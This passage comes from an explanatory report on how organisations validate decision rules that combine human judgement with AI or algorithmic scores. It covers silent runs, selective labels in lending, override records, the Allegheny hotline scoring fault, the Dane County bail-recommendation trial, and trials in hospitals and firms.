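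A test for a particular organisation can avoid some of these weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which two groups of physicians diagnosed the same six written cases. One group had access to ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Giving both groups the same cases separates the effect of the errors from the difficulty of the cases. The heart-sound study could do this only through its physicians' unaided answers.

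The deliberate errors should resemble those the model is likely to make. A clinic might collect its model's past mistakes, or reproduce a known fault such as wrong scanner settings, and mix these errors with correct outputs at a plausible rate. It should use past cases, so that no planted error affects a patient's treatment, and explain the deception to participants afterwards.

The management writer Mark Neely argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) that such tests should be routine. He advises executives to plant known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. This is his opinion, and he offers no trial of the practice. The catch rate is simple to measure, but a precise estimate takes many cases. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of 11 points, so the true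 rate could plausibly be as low as 40% or as high as 80%. Measuring it to within five points either way would take about 370 planted errors. If one output in ten is wrong, reviewers would have to check about 3,700 cases.

Besides the catch rate, the validator has to count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, but others in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing errors, even though the system was performing as expected. If reviewers of 200 outputs catch 12 of the 20 errors but overturn 18 of the 180 correct outputs, the final decisions contain 26 errors, six more than without review.

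## Silent runs and workplace records

A silent run tests a rule on live cases for the first time. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model scores each new case in the background, while the software logs the scores but hides them from the staff who make the decisions. Staff work as before, so a faulty model can't lead them into a mistake.

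### What to log, and for how long

For each case, the log should contain the time, the model version, the inputs as the model received them, the score and what the rule would have done. The validator later adds the staff's decision and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model before the run starts. If someone retrains it halfway through, the log covers two models and may have too few cases to test either. The paper also recommends tracking missing data, delays, calibration, results for subgroups, and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for.

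Because staff don't see the scores, a silent run produces the independent judgements that averaging and tie-break rules need. Suppose a clinic orders a second reading whenever doctor and model disagree, and its replay led it to plan for 120 second readings per 1,000 scans. If doctor and model disagree on 180 of the first 1,000 live scans, the clinic learns that it will need 50% more second readings than planned, before it knows any outcomes. It still doesn't know how accurate the second readers would be, because nobody has made those readings.

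*Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary on silent trials in health care, lists choosing risk thresholds and testing workflow integration among the uses of these trials. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS evaluation of a chest X-ray tool used its silent results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents. But a silent run can test only part of the workflow. It can show whether the score arrives before the radiologist opens the scan, but not what the radiologist would do with the score.

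The length of the run depends on how many cases the validator needs and how long their outcomes take to appear. If 5% of scanned patients have the disease, it takes 2,000 scans to include 100 of them, or 25 weeks at 80 scans a week. If the clinic judges accuracy against a year of follow-up, the last result arrives about 18 months after the start. Missing inputs, a changed case mix and high disagreement rates show up within weeks, so the clinic can deal with those first. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. This shortens the wait, but the correlation has to hold for the cases where the rule would change the decision.

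Monthly results need to be read cautiously. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London and summarises predictions for 1,052 admissions by month, or about 175 a month. If a model is right 80% of the time, the standard error for one month is three percentage points, so a fall from 82% to 78% between two months is not evidence that the model has got worse.

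### A fault that a replay could not find

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. On images held back from the original collection, a randomly chosen obstructed kidney scored higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time. In a silent run from August to December 2020, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 that were not obstructed.

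The team first suspected the case mix, because the new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. Adding the child's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the figure only to 51%. Most of the trouble came from the file format, because the original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before scoring them, the figure rose to 85%. A replay could not have exposed this fault, because the stored images were already JPEGs.

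Kwong and colleagues had found the repair by experimenting on the data from the first silent run, so those data could no longer provide a fair test. They retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where the figure was 91%. The model also detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but a model that detects 60% of obstructed kidneys would do the same about one time in 20.

The outcome in this study was whether the child eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction. Surgeons partly decide this, so the model may have learned to predict what these surgeons do, which is not quite the same as which children need an operation.

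### Guidance for hospitals

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of silent trials led by the university's researchers. The researchers found no formal guidelines for running these trials, and methods varied widely. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. An international project called CANAIRI is preparing guidance.

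*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely for empirical studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. Few followed AI in live use, and radiology and high-income settings dominated. The review covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so it would have missed hospitals' internal reports.

More specific advice is available for individual specialties. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends subgroup checks during the silent stage. It also recommends testing difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see any output.

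A hospital should keep the results of the silent run after launch, because a model can look less accurate when its alerts help patients, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out. Suppose 40 of 100 high-scoring patients would deteriorate without early treatment, as their scores predict, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents half of these cases. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so a well-calibrated model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. The silent run measured calibration before the alerts could change outcomes.

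### Behaviour in the laboratory and at work

A silent run doesn't show how people respond to the model. Experiments measure that response, but people may behave differently at work. In a study that David Gur and colleagues reported in 2008, nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, screening mammograms they had already read in the clinic. They had performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Someone validating a rule with only the laboratory readings would have underestimated how well the radiologists performed in the clinic and overestimated how much they differed.

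Base rates can have the opposite effect. In a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People who expect few cancers also tend to raise fewer false alarms, so the extra misses don't necessarily mean the radiologists were worse at telling the cases apart.

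The difference still matters for a tie-break rule, because no second reader sees the cancers that both the model and the first reader miss. If the model misses 20% of cancers and its errors are independent of the first reader's, the share that both miss is 2.4% at the first reader's laboratory miss rate and 6% at the clinic rate.

More recent evidence suggests that rarity can make people recognise something more or less often, depending on the people and the task. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiment with novices, participants recognised smooth galaxies more often when these were rare. A validator therefore can't apply a correction factor from mammography to other settings.

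Stakes are even harder to reproduce in an experiment. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova argue in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that child-welfare workers may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. They cite research in which accountability reduced over-reliance, and other research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased it. Real work often involves both accountability and time pressure, so workers may over-rely on predictions more or less than an experiment suggests.

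### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Workplace records describe decisions that had real consequences, but those decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can see. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

Suppose a new lending rule would approve 700 of a bank's past applicants. The bank approved 575 of them at the time, and 46 defaulted. It refused the other 125, so it doesn't know how many of them would have defaulted. If none had, the default rate under the rule would be 46/700, or 6.6%. If all had, it would be (46 + 125)/700, or 24.4%. The true rate for these applicants must lie in that range. If the bank will accept a default rate of at most 12%, it cannot decide from these records alone whether to adopt the rule.

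The bank can narrow the range by adding assumptions, most commonly that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar recorded details. Suppose 475 of the approved applicants had low model scores, and 19 of them (4%) defaulted. The other 100 had higher scores, and 27 defaulted. If 25 of the refused applicants had low scores and 100 had higher ones, the bank would expect 1 + 27 = 28 more defaults, for a total of 74 and a rate of 10.6%. This estimate is too low if loan officers refused people for good reasons that they did not record, such as an employer about to close. Combination rules are meant to use this kind of private information, so the assumption is least safe when the officers' judgement adds a lot to the model's predictions.

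A weaker assumption is that refused applicants were at least as risky as approved ones with similar scores. The 10.6% then becomes the lower limit, and the upper limit stays at 24.4%. Even this assumption can fail if officers held one group of applicants to a stricter standard, because the people they refused from that group may have been safer than the people they approved from other groups.

The bank could also assume a maximum default rate for the refused applicants. Of the approved applicants, 8% defaulted. If the refused applicants would have defaulted at no more than three times that rate, at most 30 of the 125 would have defaulted, and the upper limit on the overall default rate falls to 76/700, or 10.9%. No data support the choice of three, so it is more useful to calculate how high the rate among the refused would have to be to change the decision. The decision changes at an overall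 rate of 12%, which means 84 defaults, 38 of them among the refused applicants. That is 30% of the refused group, almost four times the rate among the approved. The bank's credit staff can then discuss whether a rate that high is plausible.

Differences between officers can also help estimate the default rate among all applicants, including those the bank rejected. Suppose the bank assigned applications to officers more or less at random, and its most lenient officer received 100 of the 700. That officer approved 95 of them, and nine defaulted. Only the outcomes of the five rejected applications are unknown, so the default rate for all 100 lies between 9% and 14%. The method fails if the lenient officer received easier cases, perhaps because of the branch where they worked. It also uses only 100 applications, so the 9% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

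Some of the 125 may have borrowed elsewhere, and credit bureau records may show whether they repaid. But other lenders charge different rates and lend different amounts, and the records still can't show whether applicants refused by every lender would have repaid.

### What an override rate leaves out

Override records show when staff departed from a model's recommendation, but managers often summarise them as a single rate, which doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose two offices each override 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, a rate of 20%. In the first office, 150 of the overrides are right and 50 are wrong, so staff make 100 more correct decisions than if they had followed the model every time. In the second, those figures are reversed, so staff make 100 fewer.

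A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues note that close agreement between a model and its users may reflect sensible reliance or over-reliance. The validator has to examine the recommendations staff accepted, as well as those they overrode, to tell which it is.

Suppose staff override 80 of 1,000 recommendations, and independent reviewers find that 50 of these overrides were right. The reviewers also check a random 230 of the 920 accepted recommendations and find that 23 were wrong, which suggests about 92 errors among all 920. The model therefore made about 142 errors, and staff caught 50 of them, or 35%. The other 30 overrides replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The reviewers should not know which recommendations staff overrode, and they need a standard other than the staff's decision. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which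 AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with the people doing the same work were human errors.

Where selective labels are a problem, the validator should separate overrides by direction. If an officer approves a loan that the model would refuse, the records will show whether the borrower repaid, but if the officer refuses a loan that the model would approve, there is no repayment to record. An officer who overrides the model only to refuse loans will therefore never have an override recorded as a mistake.

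### Ordering, pricing and forecasting

Studies of overrides in business reach different conclusions, partly because they use different standards. In 2010, Van Donselaar and colleagues reported that supermarket managers often changed automatic order recommendations by moving orders from busy days to quieter ones. Fogliato and colleagues note that these managers allowed for the cost of handling products in the store, which the software left out. If an early order adds €4 in storage but saves €10 in labour, the override is right, though it would look like a mistake to someone who counted only the cost of stock.

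The measured benefit of human overrides also depends on the pricing rule they are compared with. In 2015, Phillips and colleagues estimated that a car lender's sales staff raised profits by about 11% when they adjusted its list prices, but that a well-optimised central system would have raised profits more. In pricing for business customers, according to research that Fogliato and colleagues cite, human judgement can add profit when a quotation has unusual or complex features that the model doesn't capture.

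Forecasting records are easier to use, because actual sales can be compared with both the model's forecast and the planner's. The results still differ between firms, and in Fildes and colleagues' data they also depended on the direction and size of the planner's adjustment. The validator should therefore report results separately by product, direction and size.

The selective labels problem can also occur here if a shop runs out of stock. Suppose the model forecasts demand of 120 units for a week, the planner cuts this to 80, and the shop stocks and sells 80. The planner's forecast looks perfect, but customers might have bought 120. The validator should mark such weeks and treat recorded sales as a lower limit on demand.

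Comparing products that planners adjusted with products they left alone is also a mistake. Planners intervene where they expect trouble, so the adjusted products may have larger errors even if every adjustment helped. Firms can avoid this problem by randomising who may override the model, as Kesavan and Kushwaha did in the automotive industry.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Sometimes an accident produces a useful comparison. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gives each call a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

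The workers did respond to the tool. They investigated 65% of calls that qualified for the flag before the tool was introduced, and 77% afterwards. The share of other calls they investigated fell from 61% to 49%.

The county later discovered that a software fault had made some database queries return zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. Fogliato and colleagues calculated what the tool should have shown for 10,946 calls. They compared decisions on wrongly and correctly scored calls, adjusting for the correct score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Their regression results imply the following odds, relative to correctly scored calls. The last column covers only calls that workers chose to investigate.

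| Error on the screen | Odds of an investigation | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Score too low and flag missing | 1.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Score too high | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Score too high and flag shown by mistake | 2.4 times | 0.3 times |

There is good evidence that workers did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated more of the calls whose scores were too low, although following the screen would have led them to investigate fewer. The county also more often found that the family needed services or that an earlier case should be reopened.

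The workers' decisions to investigate these calls are weaker evidence that they noticed the errors. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the inputs only if the true number was above zero, so the fault would have tended to affect families with more history in the records. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that the errors were partly predictable from the features of the case. Workers may have investigated these calls because the allegations sounded serious, without suspecting the score.

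The study also has no outcomes for the calls that workers closed, so it can't show how many children they wrongly left without an investigation. Offering services to a family is another decision by the county and doesn't directly measure harm to a child.

The last row of the table may show over-reliance. When the flag appeared by mistake, workers seem to have investigated more often, and the investigations less often proved necessary. There were only 41 such calls, and the increase in investigations was not significant at the researchers' 1% level. But a validator should look at these calls separately, because they were the ones where disagreeing with the tool required a supervisor's approval.

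The records can also be used to compare racial groups without outcome data. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, the same gap of nine percentage points as before. If the tool alone had made the decisions at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The workers' gap was smaller, but without outcomes for every call, nobody can tell whether their decisions matched the children's needs better than the tool's would have.

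These workers had advantages that others may lack. They heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment had less information, and their accuracy fell as the AI became less reliable. An organisation should check what information its staff have besides the score, and look separately at staff who have never worked without the tool.

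People may also correct errors mostly in one direction. In a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, judges in Maryland received sentencing recommendations that contained calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly low.

### What advisers know about students

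Because of the software fault, the hotline researchers could compare the score on the screen with a correct one. Most records don't allow this comparison. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at academic risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did by choosing from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule. The old risk scores were not available, so the researchers could not tell when an adviser had departed from the software's assessment.

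They asked instead whether an adviser's choices about interventions predicted students' later results in ways that administrative data could not explain. They adapted a test that Alur and colleagues had developed for predictions. They paired students with nearly identical administrative data, then made many copies of the records, randomly swapping the interventions within pairs in each copy. If the real interventions predict results better than those in almost all the copies, the administrative data cannot account for the link.

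Five of the 20 interventions passed. Developing a degree plan predicted high grades, and recommending a schedule predicted that the student would enrol again. The other three predicted lower grades: asking the student to book an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress towards the degree.

These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the analysis, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67% were potentially based on expertise. The estimate is generous because it counts every intervention of a type that passed. Advisers routinely recommended a schedule to most students, and students who already planned to return were likely to ask for one.

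The negative results are even more ambiguous. Suppose 30% of students whom advisers ask to book an appointment go on to get high grades, compared with 45% of otherwise similar students. The request might have done harm. Or it might have helped, because the advisers had spotted students in trouble, only 20% of whom would have got high grades without it. The records would look the same in both cases. Schechtman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data on students' features, advisers' actions and later results cannot show whether an action was expertly chosen.

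The advisers' written comments help to separate these explanations. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking a student to book an appointment, 109 were low engagement, often because the student had missed an earlier meeting. This fits the idea that advisers were reaching students in trouble. Other comments describe knowledge that would be hard to put into a database, such as a health condition that meant a student needed classrooms close together. But missed meetings are easy to record, and if the university added them to the model, advisers who acted on them would no longer be using information the model lacks.

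## Randomised trials in the workplace

The Georgia State records could not show whether asking students to book an appointment harmed them or whether the request went to students who were already in trouble. If the university had chosen at random which flagged students received the request, the two groups would otherwise have differed only by chance, and a clear difference in their later grades would have been the effect of the request. In a randomised trial of a combination rule, the organisation likewise chooses at random where the rule applies, and staff make decisions that have real consequences.

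### What to randomise

To test whether its doctors make better decisions when they see a model's score, a health service can randomise by patient, doctor, clinic or week. Each choice measures a slightly different effect.

| Unit assigned at random | What the comparison estimates | What can bias it or make it imprecise |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The effect of showing the score on one case, to people who see it on some of their cases | People carry over what they learn from cases with a score to cases without one |
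| Person | The effect of working under the rule all the time | Colleagues discuss the scores, and a few unusually good people can dominate a small group |
| Site | The effect on a whole workplace, including changes in how staff share the work | Sites differ in many ways, there are seldom many of them, and staff move between them |
| Period | The effect of switching the rule on and off in one workplace | Habits outlast the switch, and the mix of cases changes over the year |

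Randomising cases needs the smallest trial because each doctor is compared with themselves. But seeing scores on some cases can change how a doctor handles the others, and this contamination can bias the result in either direction. In Green and Chen's loan task, people who had seen the algorithm's earlier predictions made better first estimates on later cases. In a case-randomised trial, this learning would improve decisions in both groups, so the difference between them would not include that benefit. If doctors instead grew careless when the score was missing, their decisions without it would be worse than before the trial, and the score would look more useful than it is.

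Randomising people avoids most of this but requires many of them. Suppose 20 doctors each decide 500 cases, and any two decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05. The multiplier from the discussion of sample sizes is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so the 10,000 cases carry as much information as 385 independent ones. Running the trial for longer would hardly help, because 20 doctors can never provide more than the equivalent of 20/0.05 = 400 independent cases, so the health service would have to recruit more doctors.

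### A risk score for one judge

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a case-randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between a signature bond, for which the arrested person pays nothing, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local information into a recommendation.

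*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that the trial had only one judge, who saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. Alternating in this way is as good as random assignment if nobody can influence how cases are numbered. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The software also computed recommendations for the cases in which the judge did not see them, which makes the following comparison possible.

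| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Only the tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, so the tool seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people did.

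To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. They count a decision as correct if people who would misbehave on a signature bond get cash bail and everyone else gets a signature bond. Nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with these results:

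| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then misbehaved | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, then behaved | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 260 |

The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond. If 10 more of them got one when the judge saw the recommendation, then 10 fewer must have got cash bail unnecessarily. With the recommendation, 20 fewer people also got a signature bond and misbehaved, so the judge made 30 fewer mistakes, although the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown.

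The two kinds of mistake need not count equally. If ℓ is the cost of unnecessary cash bail relative to a signature bond for someone who misbehaves, the change in the average cost per case is

change in (signature bond, misbehaved) − ℓ × change in (signature bond, behaved)

where both changes are shares of all cases. In the example, with ℓ = 1, this is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects people's behaviour only through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. That would be false if people behaved differently because the judge told them their scores. Judges in Dane County can also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. If the judge responded to a high score by ordering monitoring along with a signature bond, and the monitoring kept the person out of trouble, the method would wrongly assume that the person would have stayed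 out of trouble without it. The method also counts cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime under either decision, even though the bail prevents nothing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's overall error rate, or in either kind of mistake, for any of the three outcomes. But a simple comparison of two groups this size has a standard error of roughly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement or harm of three or four points. The researchers describe their results as an illustration of the method because they used interim data.

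The trial had no group of cases decided by the tool alone, so the comparison between the judge and the tool depends on the cases where they disagreed. When the recommendation was hidden from the judge, there were 195 cases where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so those people's behaviour on a signature bond is known. Suppose 20 of them committed a violent crime. The tool would have been right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, which is 155 more mistakes than the judge made. In another 89 cases, the judge chose cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, so how those people would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. Even if the tool was right about all 89, it would have made 66 more mistakes than the judge overall. If it was wrong about all of them, it would have made 244 more.

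When the outcome is more common, the same calculation may not show whether the tool or the judge makes more mistakes. If 58 of the 195 had committed a new crime of any kind, the tool would have made between 10 fewer and 168 more mistakes than the judge. The published analysis narrows such ranges by also using cases where the judge saw the recommendation, and by comparing the tool with the judge among people with similar characteristics.

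The tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, for all three outcomes. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher. The paper's introduction also reports a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates, but a later analysis favours the judge on that outcome only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. If the two are equally bad, the data do not clearly favour the judge or the tool. For violent crime, the data favour the judge at any ratio of 0.35 or more. They do not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

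Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at when showing the recommendation would help. The best simple policy they found was to show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime were relatively high and the tool had also flagged a risk of violence, which would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. They also had Llama 3, an openly available language model, decide from the same information, and it too set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Each result compares an algorithm with one person, so results could differ in a county with a harsher or less experienced judge.

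### When the trial changes the response

The judge in Dane County saw a recommendation in only half of the cases. Raji and Liu argue that this could change how a judge responds to the recommendations, because people prefer to decide all their cases the same way. A judge who often has to work without recommendations may choose to ignore them altogether.

In Raji and Liu's simplest model, a judge follows every recommendation if more than a certain share of past cases came with one, and otherwise follows none. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the judge recommendations in half of the cases finds no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation once the county used the tool for everyone. Raji and Liu supported the argument with a simulation that used data from the Dane County trial. The simulation shows that trial design could distort the estimate, but it doesn't show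 that the judge in that trial behaved as the model assumes.

Real people may respond in the opposite way. Noti and Chen's participants were more likely to accept advice when they saw it on only some of their cases. A trial that shows the score on half of the cases could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of full use. An organisation with enough staff can measure this by randomising at two levels. It first randomly assigns people to see the score on either a quarter or three-quarters of their cases, then randomly picks those cases for each person. If the effect differs between the two groups, the organisation can't simply apply either result to everyone.

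In Raji and Liu's models, a trial's result can also depend on the share of cases for which staff see the model's flags and on which model is used. People have limited time to act on flags, so they respond less as flags become more frequent. Suppose a model flags 10% of cases and a ward has time to follow up flags on 7%. If the trial shows staff the flags for only half of the cases, they see flags on 5% and can follow up all of them. After launch they see flags on 10% and have to ignore some. People may also respond less after seeing the model make mistakes, so the choice of model for the trial affects how far they trust it. This can happen only if they learn the outcomes while the trial is still running, and loan officers, for example, usually do not.

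### Repeated exposure

Even if every case comes with a score, people may respond differently after six months from how they did in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical. Only 51 of the trials dealt with changes in behaviour over time. The paper proposes four effects to measure, which are easiest to see with an example. Suppose doctors have these accuracies in the sixth month of a trial:

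| Experience before month six | Model in month six? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the model | No | 80% |
| Never had the model | Yes | 86% |
| Always had the model | Yes | 82% |
| Always had the model | No | 77% |

The immediate effect is the difference between people who have just received the model and people who have never had it, here +6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have always had the model and those who have just received it. Here it is −4, perhaps because people who are used to the model check its answers less carefully. Their sum, +2, is the global effect, which is what the organisation gains by giving everyone the model permanently. The skilling effect is the change in how well people work alone after they get used to the model and then lose it. Here it is −3, so the doctors have become worse.

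A one-week trial would show a gain close to six points and might lead the clinic to expect three times the lasting benefit. A six-month trial that randomised cases could be nearly as misleading. If seeing the model on half of the cases has half of each long-term effect, doctors would be right on 84% of the cases with the model and 78.5% of those without it, a difference of 5.5 points. Part of that difference would arise because using the model had made the doctors less accurate without it.

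A short trial could also lead the organisation to reject a useful model. If the model slows people down at first but they later learn when to trust it, the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to separate the four effects. One group has the model throughout the trial and another never has it. A third group starts without it and receives it on staggered dates, and a fourth starts with it and loses it on staggered dates. In any month, the trial therefore includes people with each of the four kinds of experience in the table. The design spreads staff over more groups, so each estimate is less precise. An organisation that needs only the global effect can get a more precise estimate by giving the model to a random half of its staff for the whole trial.

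The design assumes that nobody changes the model during the trial. The model should also run on the cases where staff do not see its output, so that the validator can compare cases where it gave the same recommendation.

### Two trials in emergency departments

A 2026 hospital study appears to show the effect of time directly. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* paper on SHAKED, a system of several language models that advises doctors in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' share of use fell from 68% to 30%.

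That fall took place over the four weeks, not within a shift as the headline might suggest. In a separate result, the odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%) with each extra hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 17% six hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but a growing queue or a different mix of patients late in the shift could have had the same effect.

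Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the system, but this could have been due to chance (P = 0.077). The P-value implies a 95% interval from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer. The system's developers had claimed that it cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes (Technion UK, 2026). The measures may not be identical, and the developers' figures may come from a different period, but the study gives little support for savings of that size.

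Although Yesil calls the study a trial, his account does not mention random assignment of patients, doctors or units. Even if the unit that got the system had been chosen at random, the study would have compared it with only one other unit, so differences in staff or patients could look like an effect of the system. The decline in use is better established, because it does not depend on comparing the units.

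Low use also makes a benefit harder to detect. If the system saves 20 minutes per patient when a doctor opens it, but doctors open it for 30% of patients, the average saving is six minutes. Detecting a saving of six minutes instead of 20 takes about 11 times as many patients. A validator should therefore log use each week and base the size of the trial on the use expected later, rather than on first-week use, which early enthusiasm may raise.

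The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, which randomised patients, shows that an accurate model can fail to affect decisions even when doctors look at its output. ReachMD reports that the trial's risk score distinguished well between patients with good and bad prospects, with an area under the curve of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors saw the score after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan. They changed the plan for one of 644 patients, and admissions and length of stay were similar with and without the score.

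Because only one plan changed, the score could not have improved outcomes through better treatment decisions, however good it was. As Wang and Baiocchi point out, an algorithm affects patients through what doctors do, so a null result may mean that the advice reached doctors in an unhelpful way. Showing the score earlier might have helped, though it could also have made doctors more willing to follow a wrong score. Recording decisions as well as outcomes at least shows whether the advice failed to change decisions or the changed decisions failed to improve outcomes.

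### Two trials in business

Some firms have used field experiments to change the rule itself. In an experiment published in 2022, Jiankun Sun and colleagues studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells them which box to use and how to fill it. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had found a better solution and sometimes because the prescribed packing was too difficult.

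The researchers trained a model to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the original algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The time saving is the more convincing result. Packers have less reason to switch boxes if the instructions already specify a larger one, so fewer switches alone do not show that the work has improved. The firm also has to weigh the time saved against the cost of any extra packaging. Because the trial randomised orders, packers could receive both kinds of instruction in the same shift, so it provides little evidence about whether they would trust the algorithm more after months of instructions that were easier to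 follow.

An experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, published in 2020, tested the effect of letting merchants at a car parts retailer override the decisions of a data-driven tool. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but did harm with mature and declining ones.

One would expect this if merchants have private information mainly about newer products, for which the tool has little sales history. A firm that looked only at the average might abolish overrides and lose the merchants' contribution where it was valuable. Allowing overrides only for growing products would be a sensible rule to try next, but it would need its own test, because merchants with fewer products to override might take more care over each one or might stop following the market closely.

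### One or two readers for each mammogram

The trials described so far tested advice, instructions or a right. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a complete combination rule in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design and the planned safety analysis in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

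Radiologists in the AI group saw the score in every case. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without help and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. Under the protocol, they also had to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

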